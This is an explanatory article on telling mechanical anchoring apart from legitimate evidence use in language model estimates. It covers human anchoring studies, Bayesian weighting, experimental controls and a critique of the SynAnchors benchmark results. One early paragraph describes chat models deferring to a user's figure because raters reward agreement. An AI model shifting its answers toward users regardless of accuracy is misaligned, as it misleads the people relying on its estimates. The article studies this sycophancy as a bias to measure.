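# Telling anchoring from evidence use in language model estimates

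## What anchoring is and why a shifted estimate is ambiguous

Anchoring is the shift of a numerical estimate towards a number that came before it. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, and researchers now look for it in large language models. People often ask these models for a probability, a price or a mark out of ten for an essay, and many of these requests already contain a number.

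Suppose someone asks a model how many books the public library of a small Portuguese town holds, and the model answers 60,000. In a fresh conversation, the person first asks whether the library holds more or fewer than 200,000 books, then asks for an estimate, and the model answers 95,000. The 200,000 is the anchor, a number included in the prompt (the text the model receives) before the model gives its estimate. The 60,000 is the baseline, the same model's answer to the same question with no anchor in the prompt. The rise of 35,000 books is the anchoring effect, a term that covers any shift towards the anchor, whatever its cause.

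The answer could have gone up because of mechanical anchoring, a shift that does not depend on the anchor's value as evidence. In that case, the 200,000 would have raised the answer just as much if the prompt had described it as the output of a random generator. Or the model may have used the number as a clue. It has little information about this library, and someone who mentions 200,000 may have more, so a sensible person would also move part of the way toward that number. This is evidence use, and the shift grows and shrinks with the anchor's value as evidence.

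The model may also be deferring to the person who supplied the number. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to like agreement. A model trained this way may shift its estimate towards the user's figure even when the user clearly knows nothing about libraries. Deference is hard to classify because it varies with the source of the number, as evidence use does, but depends on the source's standing in the conversation rather than its accuracy. An experiment that attributes the same number to a die and then to a professor changes both standing and accuracy at once.

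The ordinary rules of conversation can also make a number informative, because people rarely mention one for no reason. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000), a review of the research on people, notes that participants may reason that the experimenter would not have brought the number up unless it mattered, a worry it traces to the philosopher Paul Grice. In an example from *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, aliens abduct you and ask whether they built their spaceship's engine more or less than 40 million years ago, then ask for your best guess at its age. You would be foolish to ignore the 40 million. Shifting an estimate for this reason is a kind of evidence use, with the wording of the question as the evidence.

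Researchers try to block the conversational inference by saying where the number came from. An anchor is irrelevant if its stated source, such as a random generator, makes it uninformative about the question, and informative if its stated source, such as the town's librarian, bears on the question. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses these labels for the two conditions of its anchoring experiment on models. Chapman and Johnson mention a study of people that used an irrelevant anchor, in which participants estimated when Attila the Hun was defeated after considering a number built from their own phone numbers.

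### The wheel of fortune

The most famous irrelevant anchor is a number from a wheel of fortune, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun in front of participants in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. The number was between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

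The gap of 20 points looks like purely mechanical anchoring, since a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, but later work makes that less certain. The LessWrong essay describes two experiments that used dice to generate an anchor for the prices people set for goods, one by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis in 2012 and one by Ioannidis and Offerman in 2020. Neither found any anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, but also evidence that the effect shrinks or even disappears when the anchors are random numbers.

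In 2014 the Many Labs project, a large replication, gave four estimation problems to about 5,000 people and found strong anchoring. But it told them which side of the anchor the true value was on, while the original study had only asked them. This gave participants a little information about the answer, so the result is less useful for telling anchoring from evidence use than it might have been.

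Inferences about why the experimenter mentioned a number probably don't explain all of human anchoring. In a 1999 experiment that used social security numbers as anchors, about 34% of participants said the numbers were informative, yet the anchor affected them less than it affected the others. A companion study found the opposite pattern. In both studies, Chapman and Johnson report, the anchor still affected people who called it uninformative.

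### The anchoring index

To compare anchoring across questions, researchers need a common scale. The usual one comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. One group of students, the calibration group, estimated a list of quantities with no anchors. The experimenters took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for everyone else. The anchoring index is then

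$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

An index of 0 means the choice of anchor made no difference to the estimates, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles, figures repeated in *What have I just done?*, a later study of anchoring and memory. The median estimates were 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one, so the index is (1,500 − 300) / (2,000 − 70) = 1,200 / 1,930, or about 0.62. The same calculation for the wheel of fortune gives 20 / 55, or 0.36. The index doesn't measure accuracy. The Mississippi is about 2,340 miles long, and the students with no anchor said 800, so the high anchor made people's answers much more accurate.

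*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests classic psychological effects on language models, gives a human benchmark of about 0.49. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6 across several human studies. Comparing a model's index with these figures does not reliably show whether the model is more or less biased than a person, because the 1995 questions gave no source for their anchors. A student could reasonably take 2,000 miles as a hint, so the human figure may mix mechanical anchoring with evidence use in unknown proportions. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* nevertheless treats an index above 0.4, together with statistical significance, as obvious anchoring. Its own numerical anchors are random and irrelevant, so its results are not directly comparable with the human figure.

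The formula also varies between papers. The same study takes the absolute value of the index, so a model would score as anchored even if its estimates moved away from the anchors. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* uses the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, which measures shifts as ratios and suits quantities with no upper limit.

### Two psychological accounts

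Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) describe this process as a loop in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. A person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer, shifts it if it is not, and repeats this until they reach a plausible value. Someone who finds anything between 25% and 45% plausible for the African countries question would stop at 45% when starting from 65%, and at 25% when starting from 10%, which matches the medians reported in 1974. Lieder and colleagues (2017) argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that stopping early is a sensible way to save time and effort.

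If that is right, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no such effect. The test was imperfect, because in the first study the hurried group took less than half as long as the others but did not report feeling more time pressure. An older result is harder to explain by adjustment. Only 15% of Jacowitz and Kahneman's calibration group had given estimates above the high anchor, yet a much larger share of the anchored students said that the truth lay above it. Their judgement had already shifted at the comparison question, before they had any estimate to adjust. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) keeps the adjustment account only for anchors that people come up with themselves and know to be wrong but close, such as 0°C for the freezing point of vodka.

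The rival account, selective accessibility, attributes anchoring to memory. To compare the library with 200,000 books, a person looks for ways in which it might be that large, and those thoughts are still easy to recall when they make their estimate. Chapman and Johnson describe evidence for this. Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether the mean annual temperature in Germany was above or below either 5°C or 20°C, then timed how quickly they recognised words. The 5°C group was faster with "cold" and "snow", and the 20°C group with "hot" and "sun". Asking people for a reason against the anchor weakens anchoring, but asking for a reason in its favour has no effect, as if they had already thought of one. Röseler and colleagues, however, consider the account falsified by two later studies.

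Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, tracked people's eyes and concluded that both processes operate. People answered more slowly and had wider pupils when the anchor was further from the truth, which the researchers interpreted as the effort of adjusting. Anchors also sped up visual search, which the researchers interpreted as the anchor guiding what people looked for. Both findings fit the accounts, but an implausible number could slow people down for many other reasons, and the explanation in humans is still unsettled after fifty years.

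### How a language model produces a number

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or a few digits. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A number like 95,000 may take several tokens, in which case its probability is the product of each token's probability given the text before it.

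Picking a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has only three possible answers to the library question, each a single token. At a temperature of 1, it gives 60,000 with probability 0.5, 95,000 with probability 0.3 and 150,000 with probability 0.2. Halving the temperature raises the probability of 60,000 to about 0.66. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 1.

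This means luck could also explain the opening case. At a temperature of 1, this model would answer 95,000 three times in ten without an anchor. Comparing one answer with the anchor to one without therefore can't show that the anchor changed the estimate, which is why *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* asks a model each numerical question 100 times with the anchor and 100 without.

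The opposite mistake is to miss an anchor's effect. Suppose the anchor changes the three probabilities to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The average answer rises from 88,500 to 94,750, but 60,000 is still the most likely, so at a temperature of zero the model's answer stays the same and the anchor appears to have no effect. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of the candidate numbers directly.

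Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, because they are prompted or trained to. Every token after that reasoning depends on it. A model that writes that 200,000 seems high for a small town has repeated the anchor in the text, along with an argument against it.

Neither psychological account carries over to this process without further evidence. Insufficient adjustment requires a starting value, a series of steps and a reason to stop early. A model does not get tired or bored, and when it answers without written reasoning, there are no visible steps to cut short. If stopping too soon were the problem, longer reasoning should help, but *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that it left anchoring unchanged. Selective accessibility looks more promising, since any token in the prompt can raise the probability of related ones. But the evidence for it in people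 comes from reaction times and lists of thoughts, and showing that the same mechanism operates in a model would require finding it inside the network.

Models can also show anchoring for a reason that mostly doesn't apply to people. They learn from human writing, which contains many anchored estimates and retellings of the wheel-of-fortune experiment, so a model might reproduce the 1974 result by repeating what it has read. *Anchors in the Machine* repeats the African countries question to check its method, then tries other pairs of numbers with the same 55-point gap, partly to rely less on a pair the model may have seen before.

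Whatever the mechanism, we can't call the shift from 60,000 to 95,000 excessive without some idea of how far the 200,000 should have moved the estimate.

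## How far a number should move an estimate

How far a number should move a model's estimate depends on how uncertain the estimate was beforehand and how far off the number's source tends to be. Bayes' rule, the standard probability rule for revising a belief given new evidence, combines the two.

Suppose the model's belief about some quantity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. This is its prior, and $m$ is the estimate it would give with no anchor. A source then reports a number $a$. The source's reports scatter around the true value in a bell curve of their own, with standard deviation $s$, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. Bayes' rule takes an average of $m$ and $a$ in which each counts in proportion to one over its variance:

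$$\frac{m/\sigma^2 + a/s^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2} = m + w(a - m), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

The evidential weight $w$ is how far a Bayesian reasoner would move from the prior estimate toward the reported number, as a share of the distance between the two.

Now suppose the same source reports a high number $a_H$ in one conversation and a low number $a_L$ in another. The anchoring index of a perfect Bayesian reasoner is

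$$\frac{[m + w(a_H - m)] - [m + w(a_L - m)]}{a_H - a_L} = w$$

The index should equal the evidential weight, $w$. An index of 0.5 is right if $w$ is 0.5, far too high if $w$ is 0.1, and too low if $w$ is 0.9. We can't use the index to measure bias until we know $w$.

Take a model with $m = 100$ and $\sigma = 20$, and reports of 150 and 50:

| Source of the number | Best estimate after 150 | Best estimate after 50 | Anchoring index |
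|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error $s = 20$ | 125 | 75 | 0.5 |
| Typical error $s = 60$ | 105 | 95 | 0.1 |
| Random generator | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A random generator is just as likely to produce 150 whether the truth is 80 or 120, so its number carries no information about the truth. In the formula, this case corresponds to the limit of $w$ as $s$ goes to infinity.

In the library example, the model moved its estimate by 35,000 of the 140,000 books between its baseline and the anchor, a weight of 0.25. That weight is correct if $s$ is about 1.7 times $\sigma$, meaning the user's figures are somewhat less reliable than the model's own. The shift is probably too small if the user is the librarian, and too large if the user has never heard of the town.

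### What evidence use predicts

If a model uses numbers as evidence, it should give more weight to those from more reliable sources. In the table, cutting the source's typical error from 60 to 20 makes the estimate shift five times as much, whereas mechanical anchoring would shift it equally in both cases.

The weight should also be smaller when the prior is more certain. With $s$ fixed at 20, a model whose $\sigma$ is 40 should move from 100 to 140 after a report of 150. If $\sigma$ is only 5, it should move to 103.

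Finally, an implausible number should get less weight if its source may be badly wrong. The simple formula gives every number from a source the same weight, so a report of 1,000 from the source with $s = 20$ would move the estimate to 550. But real sources misplace decimal points and misread questions. Suppose this one makes a gross mistake one time in ten, and its number is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. After a report of 150, a gross mistake is still unlikely, and the best estimate is about 124. A report of 200 fits the prior much less well, so the best estimate is only about 110. A report of 300 is almost certainly a mistake and leaves the estimate at 100.

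This makes the index depend on the anchors the experimenter picks. For the same source and the same rational reasoner, the index is 0.48 with anchors of 150 and 50, and 0.10 with anchors of 200 and 0. Two experiments could therefore produce very different indices for a model that reasoned rationally in both.

### Checking the weight against the truth

Researchers who know the right answers can also test, without measuring a model's prior, whether it gave a number too much weight. For each of many questions, they subtract the model's estimate from the right answer and from the number. A negative correlation between the two differences across questions means the model gave the number too much weight, and a positive correlation means it gave the number too little.

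To see why, suppose the model moves by a share $v$ of the distance when it should move by $w$. The truth minus the model's estimate then averages $(w - v)(a - m)$, and the anchor minus the estimate is $(1 - v)(a - m)$. If the model stops short of the anchor, these differences have opposite signs when $v$ is larger than $w$ and the same sign when $v$ is smaller. For example, a model that moves to 125 when given 150 by the source with $s = 60$ has moved too far. The truth averages 105 in such cases, which is 20 below the estimate, while the anchor is 25 above it.

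Sampling noise can look like underuse in this test. The estimate appears in both differences, so an answer that is too high by chance lowers both and raises the correlation between them. Researchers need to average many answers to each question to remove this effect.

A worse problem arises when researchers derive anchors from the true answer, for instance by halving and doubling it. These numbers carry information about the answer even if the prompt describes them as random. A model that sensibly ignored them would appear to underuse evidence. The test is fair only if the anchors come from the kind of source the prompt describes.

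The test also evaluates the model by its actual errors, not its confidence. A model whose estimates are usually off by 40, but whose confidence would fit errors of 20, will move its estimates too little even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly to its own beliefs. The test will correctly detect underuse, but the cause is the model's overconfidence, not how it treats numbers.

Some questions have no true answer, such as how much someone would pay for a bottle of wine. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of how much people would pay for things or accept to sell them, finds a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than early studies reported. This test can't show whether that effect is too large.

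### Rational accounts of anchoring

The formula leaves out the effort of thinking. The resource-rational account counts the effort of each step of thought and defends stopping early as a sensible way to save it. In its model of estimation, a person starts at the anchor and considers small random changes one at a time. They always adopt a new value that is more probable given what they know, and sometimes adopt one that is less probable. After enough steps, the anchor no longer affects the estimate.

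Each step removes a roughly constant fraction of the anchor's remaining effect, so early steps help much more than later ones. A person with limited time should therefore stop before the effect is gone. If a fraction $b$ of it remains, their average estimate is $m + b(a - m)$. This has the same form as the Bayesian answer, but $b$ depends on how much the person values saving time and avoiding error, not on the source of the number. Once the person has started from a number, it has the same effect whether it came from a die or a librarian. So the process is mechanical anchoring, even though a rational person with limited time might choose it.

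When fitted to Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 questions, the model gives an average index of 0.53, against about 0.48 for the participants. That is close, but the fit uses two adjustable parameters, with new values for each experiment. A better test is whether people adjust more when adjusting benefits them more. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found in two experiments that people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher. This held whether people came up with the anchors themselves or the experimenters supplied them. The effect of time fits poorly with the four studies by Röseler and colleagues, in which hurrying people made no difference.

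Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker (2024), in *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes*, use Bayes' rule differently, to model quick choices between gambles. They make the anchor part of the prior. The person begins with some probability that the anchor is exactly right, spreads the rest of their belief around it, and then updates on a piece of their own knowledge. The updating is correct, but the model doesn't address whether the anchor deserved any belief in the first place, and a number from a wheel of fortune did not.

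These models reproduce two of the predictions above without any role for the source. The resource-rational model produces stronger anchoring when people are less certain, and Jacowitz and Kahneman's participants showed the same pattern. In the model of Fumarola and colleagues, knowledge that lies far from the anchor makes the anchor less likely to be exactly right, so implausible anchors have somewhat less influence. A language model that anchors less on familiar questions or absurd numbers therefore may or may not be using evidence. The prediction about source reliability distinguishes anchoring from evidence use much better, although deference to a source's standing can produce the same result. An experiment can reduce that risk by keeping the speaker the same and changing only their stated record of errors.

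### The conversational objection

The benchmark gives a random number a weight of zero. The objection is that the ordinary rules of conversation may justify giving it some.

A question can reveal what the asker believes. OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of a journal on decision-making, describes research by Reif, Larrick and Soll on people who include a number when they ask for advice. Someone might ask how long a project will take and add, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" The 8 weeks is an anchor, but it is also a rough estimate from somebody who probably knows the project.

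In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) tested whether people treat numbers this way. Under Grice's rules of conversation, listeners expect speakers to be as precise as the situation needs and no more. A speaker who gives a price as $29.75 instead of $30 therefore seems to know it better. In the formula, precision suggests a smaller $s$, so a precise number should move an estimate more, but only if a person chose to be precise.

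The researchers told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. Others saw a price that a computer program had apparently averaged from three shops. Precision made no difference to their guesses, which were $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one. This is what evidence use predicts, because an average comes out precise whether or not anyone knows much. But the sample was small, and the difference between the two sources only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.04).

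The objection is weaker for the wheel of fortune. If the wheel really picked the number, the experimenter would have asked about whatever number came up, so the question gives no clue about African countries. Only participants who doubted the wheel could have taken the number as a clue. They would have been right to doubt it, since the experimenters had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65, but neither number was a hint at the answer.

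A little doubt about a number's source justifies a small shift. Suppose the model with $m = 100$ and $\sigma = 20$ sees a prompt that attributes the number 150 to a generator that picks evenly between 0 and 200. The model gives an 80% chance that this is true and a 20% chance that the number came from somebody with a typical error of 20. Its best estimate is then about 103, an index of 0.06. So a very small index for an irrelevant anchor does not prove mechanical anchoring, but doubt would have to be much stronger to justify an index of 0.4.

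### How people treat relevant and irrelevant numbers

People give more weight to numbers that deserve it, but they don't ignore the others. *Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) presented the same information to people as either advice or an arbitrary anchor. In four experiments, the arbitrary anchor moved people's judgements, but less than the advice did. How far their judgements moved was related to their confidence only when the number was advice, which suggests that the arbitrary anchor affected them even though they did not regard it as information. It made no difference whether the advice came from a person or a computer, which suggests that people don't need a human speaker to take a number seriously. This doesn't contradict the DVD result, which concerned only the extra effect of precise numbers.

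In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) told people that some advice was useless. People's estimates still moved towards it, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had meant to use it. The researchers attributed the same amount of the shift to anchoring for good and bad advice. If this is generally true, a person's anchoring index is a fixed mechanical part plus a part that depends on the source. Subtracting the index for irrelevant anchors from the index for informative ones then removes the mechanical part. This difference, called source selectivity, is also useful for models if their mechanical part is also fixed.

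Good advice has the opposite problem. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. After each judgement, they saw the answer of one of seven artificial advisers and could revise their own. Some advisers were more accurate than the participant and others less, and some were overconfident or underconfident. The researchers measured influence as the shift divided by the distance between the participant's first judgement and the adviser's, the same ratio as $w$, and compared people's final decisions with the best Bayesian decision on every trial.

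People adapted to the different advisers, but they gave too much weight to their own judgements, and their decisions fell furthest short of the best possible with the better advisers. Telling them how accurate they and the adviser were did not fix this. The procedure may be partly responsible, because people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas in an anchoring experiment they see the number first.

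Together, these studies suggest that people give more weight to numbers from better sources, but the difference is too small. They give useless numbers too much weight and good ones too little. Averaging the weights over many sources could hide both mistakes.

The source's social standing can also matter separately from its accuracy. *Anchoring in social context* (2015) compared an anchor derived from other people with a neutral one, and paid participants for unbiased answers. The social anchor had a stronger effect, which differences in perceived relevance did not explain. Relevance also doesn't always strengthen an anchor's effect. In two preregistered experiments on a perceptual task, relevant anchors had no stronger effect than irrelevant ones, although experts anchored less than novices, as the formula predicts for people with more certain priors.

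The evidence is weakest for incidental anchors, which are numbers that happen to be nearby but that people aren't asked to compare with the answer, such as the number on a footballer's shirt. A reader's comment on *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* points to a 2008 paper by Critcher and Gilovich that found such effects, and to a much larger replication of one of its studies that found none. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports that the effect is smaller or absent for incidental anchors. The standard procedure has replicated much better, with effects in the Many Labs replication two to three times as large as in the original studies, according to Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) in *Combined Anchoring*.

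The two procedures differ mainly in whether they ask people if the answer is higher or lower than the anchor. That question implies that the number is relevant, but it also makes people think about the number. The failure of incidental anchors to shift estimates is therefore evidence against the idea that any visible number pulls estimates towards it, but it doesn't show whether the standard effect occurs because people take the number to be relevant or because they have thought about it.

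### Where the benchmark breaks down

To use the formula on a language model, researchers need the model's prior. The baseline gives them $m$, but $\sigma$ is harder to measure. They can ask the same question many times and measure the spread of the answers, but lowering the temperature narrows that spread without adding any information. They can instead ask the model for a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. A range of 67 to 133 would imply a $\sigma$ of about 20.

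These methods may disagree enough to reverse the conclusion. If $s$ is 20, the right weight is 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 20 and 0.8 when $\sigma$ is 40. A model with an index of 0.65 is therefore overusing the number if its $\sigma$ is measured as 20, but underusing it if its $\sigma$ is measured as 40.

The source's error is often just as uncertain, because a description such as "the town's librarian" doesn't include a standard deviation. In most experiments, researchers can therefore predict which of two sources should move the estimate more, but not how far either should move it.

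The formula also assumes that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's. The librarian may have taken the number from the same web page that the model learned from, in which case hearing it again adds little. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the best weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2 - \rho\sigma s}{\sigma^2 + s^2 - 2\rho\sigma s}$$

With $\sigma = 20$ and $s = 30$, the weight is 0.31 if the errors are independent and 0.14 if they have a correlation of 0.5. Courts face a version of this problem. Imhoff and Nickolaus gave 475 law students the file of a manslaughter case and found that the prosecution's and the defence's demands both influenced the sentences the students chose. They note that following a demand may be rational use of a cue instead of anchoring. A lawyer's demand may reflect knowledge of what courts usually impose. But the lawyers and the judge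 see the same evidence, so a demand adds less than an independent opinion would.

Many quantities don't follow a bell curve. The size of a library can't be negative and might be ten times the model's estimate, so a logarithmic scale suits it better. On that scale, a move from 60,000 to 95,000 covers 38% of the distance to 200,000, compared with 25% on the ordinary scale. The same answer could be an underreaction on one scale and an overreaction on the other.

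The formula fails altogether when the number describes something other than the quantity being estimated. Zhang and Schwarz asked students to guess the shooting percentage of the basketball player ranked 108th in the league. Students who knew nothing about the other players guessed 42%. Those who learned that the fifth-ranked player made about 50% of his shots guessed around 33%, presumably because a player ranked so much lower had to be much worse. They used the number as evidence, and their guesses moved away from it. A researcher who looked only for shifts towards the anchor would have missed this use of evidence.

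Most of these difficulties disappear when the number really is random. As long as the model believes the description, its estimate should not move at all, whatever the scale or the prior, so researchers can tell that it has moved too far without measuring its prior.

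## Experiments with numbers that carry no information

Suppose a prompt mentions that a slot machine stopped on 200,000, then asks how many books the Portuguese library holds. A model that accepts the description should give the same average answer whether the machine stopped on 200 or 200,000.

Any shift that persists over many answers is therefore an error. Researchers still have to show that the number caused it, because adding a number to a prompt also changes the prompt in other ways.

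### What each control rules out

The no-number baseline rules out the possibility that the model would have given the same answer without an anchor. It also shows which anchor changed the answers. Without the baseline, if a model says 60,000 after a low number and 95,000 after a high one, the low number could have pulled its answers down, the high one could have pulled them up, or both.

But the baseline prompt is shorter and doesn't mention a slot machine. Perhaps any sentence about gambling makes the model guess higher. To rule this out, researchers use high and low pairs, two prompts that are identical except for the number. Suppose the model answers 60,000 at baseline and 75,000 after the slot machine sentence, whether the machine stopped on 20,000 or 200,000. Someone who tested only the 200,000 would conclude that the number had raised the estimate. The pair gives an anchoring index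 of 0, so the increase came from the rest of the sentence, not the number.

Using more than two values is better still, because a particular number may have its own associations, as 10 does on a scale from 0 to 10. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) tested image-scoring models with six numbers from 0 to 10 and with a version of each image that had no number.

A third control replaces the number with a meaningless string of letters, as in "The slot machine stopped on QXVB". This keeps the rest of the sentence the same and rules out the explanation that any odd item in that position disturbs the answer. The string should have as many tokens as the number. This control is most useful when a study has only one anchor per question. It can also help with pairs of anchors, because two numbers such as 20 and 200,000 may differ in token length.

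The slot machine sentence controls for the conversational hint in "Is it more or less than 200,000 books?" It contains the same number but has nothing to do with libraries, so if the estimate still moves, seeing the number was enough to move it.

Finally, researchers can leave out the "higher or lower?" question, which implies that the number is relevant. The question also creates a problem specific to language models. The model's reply becomes part of the text from which it produces its estimate, so it may adjust the estimate to be consistent with that reply.

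Consistency alone can produce almost any index. Take the earlier model, which answers 60,000 with probability 0.5, 95,000 with probability 0.3 and 150,000 with probability 0.2, for an average of 88,500. Suppose the anchors are 50,000 and 100,000 and have no pull. If the model habitually replies "higher", that reply rules out none of its answers for the low anchor but leaves only 150,000 for the high one. Calculated from averages, the index is 61,500 / 50,000, or 1.23. If the model instead gives whichever reply is more likely to be right, it replies "lower" to the high anchor. This rules out 150,000 and lowers the average to about 73,000, so the index is −0.31.

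### The SynAnchors questions

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* introduced SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions that other researchers have since reused. People wrote a few examples, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated more in the same style. Human annotators then kept the questions that had checkable answers and seemed unfamiliar to common models, and looked up the true values. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the models tested, so it answered questions it had helped write.

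Forty of the questions use irrelevant anchors. These are one-step questions, each placed directly after a sentence containing an unrelated number. One such sentence is "The slot machine stopped on 114", and one of the questions asks for a pelican's weight in kilograms. Another prompt says that there are 939 socks in your drawer and asks how many billion trees grow in the Amazon rainforest (the answer is about 390).

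The other 60 are two-step questions. Each prompts the model to classify a quantity as higher or lower than the anchor, then to estimate it in the same conversation. These anchors have no stated source and lie between half and double the true value. For example, growing avocados uses 6.9 billion cubic metres of water a year, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. A model with little information about avocados would be right to treat either number as evidence. The study counts shifts on both kinds of question as anchoring, but only the one-step questions test irrelevant numbers.

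Some of the two-step questions, such as how much you would pay for a cinema ticket, also have no factual answer. When *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reused the set, only 36 of the 60 questions met its requirement for a standalone, positive factual answer.

The researchers dropped the highest and lowest 15% of the answers to each question. Two-step questions counted as anchored under the rule given earlier, a significant difference and an index above 0.4. For one-step questions, the researchers paired each answer given with the anchor, $v_{\text{anchor}}$, with one given without it, $v_{\text{orig}}$, and calculated a relative error:

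$$\text{relative error} = \text{mean of } \left|\frac{v_{\text{anchor}} - v_{\text{orig}}}{v_{\text{orig}}}\right|$$

A one-step question counted as anchored if the answers with and without the anchor differed significantly and the relative error was above 0.2.

| Model | Two-step: average index | Two-step: share anchored | One-step: relative error | One-step: share anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
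| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 0.54 | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 0.62 | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 59% | 0.30 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 0.23 | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 0.23 | 34% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 39% | 0.33 | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 0.27 | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 0.16 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 0.11 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 0.08 | 5% |
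| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 0.11 | 15% |

Larger models were generally less anchored than smaller ones. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares over all 100 questions, at 22% and 25%. The advantage of reasoning is less clear on the one-step questions alone, where GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, differed from DeepSeek-R1 by only one question. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

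Qwen3's 5% is two questions out of 40. If irrelevant numbers had no effect, a significance test at the usual 5% level would still flag about two in 40 as anchored by chance. The one-step results therefore don't show that Qwen3 responds to irrelevant numbers, although the researchers conclude that even powerful reasoning models are anchored to a non-negligible extent. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the small models, which were anchored on more than half of the questions.

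Eight of the 11 models were anchored on a smaller share of the one-step questions than of the two-step ones. The researchers suggest that irrelevant numbers form weaker connections in the model. Evidence use would also produce this pattern, since only the two-step numbers are plausible answers. But the two sets also differ in their questions, thresholds and measures, and only the two-step set includes a comparison, so the gap doesn't establish either explanation.

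A more basic flaw is that the relative error ignores the direction of the change, so random variation between answers makes it positive even if the anchor does nothing. For the library model with its three possible answers, two unrelated draws differ by 41% on average. Trimming the extremes lowers this to roughly 31%, still well above the threshold. The significance test stops most such questions from counting as anchored, but the relative errors in the table mix the anchor's effect with random variation. Small models may score worse partly because their answers vary more. The significance test also ignores direction, so a question could count as anchored when the estimates had moved away from the number.

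The study's attempts to reduce anchoring suggest that extra text can affect answers too. The researchers tried four strategies that added text or further turns to the conversation, such as asking the model to think carefully or giving it a relevant fact. The share of anchored one-step questions rose with every strategy on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The relevant fact had the largest effect, raising Llama's share from 29% to 62%. If the answers without an anchor came from prompts that also lacked the extra text, the measure would have counted the influence of that text as anchoring. Comparing high-anchor and low-anchor prompts with the same added text would have avoided this problem.

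The same study looked inside Llama-3.1-8B and found that the anchor mattered mostly in the network's early layers.

### Early results

Some early experiments found no anchoring. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) tested GPT-3 in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*. Because GPT-3 could already answer the classic questions, such as the number of countries in Africa, they asked it to complete a line of code giving the length of a string of symbols. The strings were 40 to 60 symbols long, a range in which GPT-3 could only estimate the length. An earlier line of code set an unrelated variable to either a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90).

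The average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones, so the numbers had no effect. With two unrelated variables instead of one, the estimates were 41.1 and 39.9, a small shift away from the anchors. In two further versions, the anchors were the lengths of other strings in the prompt, and estimates again moved away from them, by up to 3.7 symbols.

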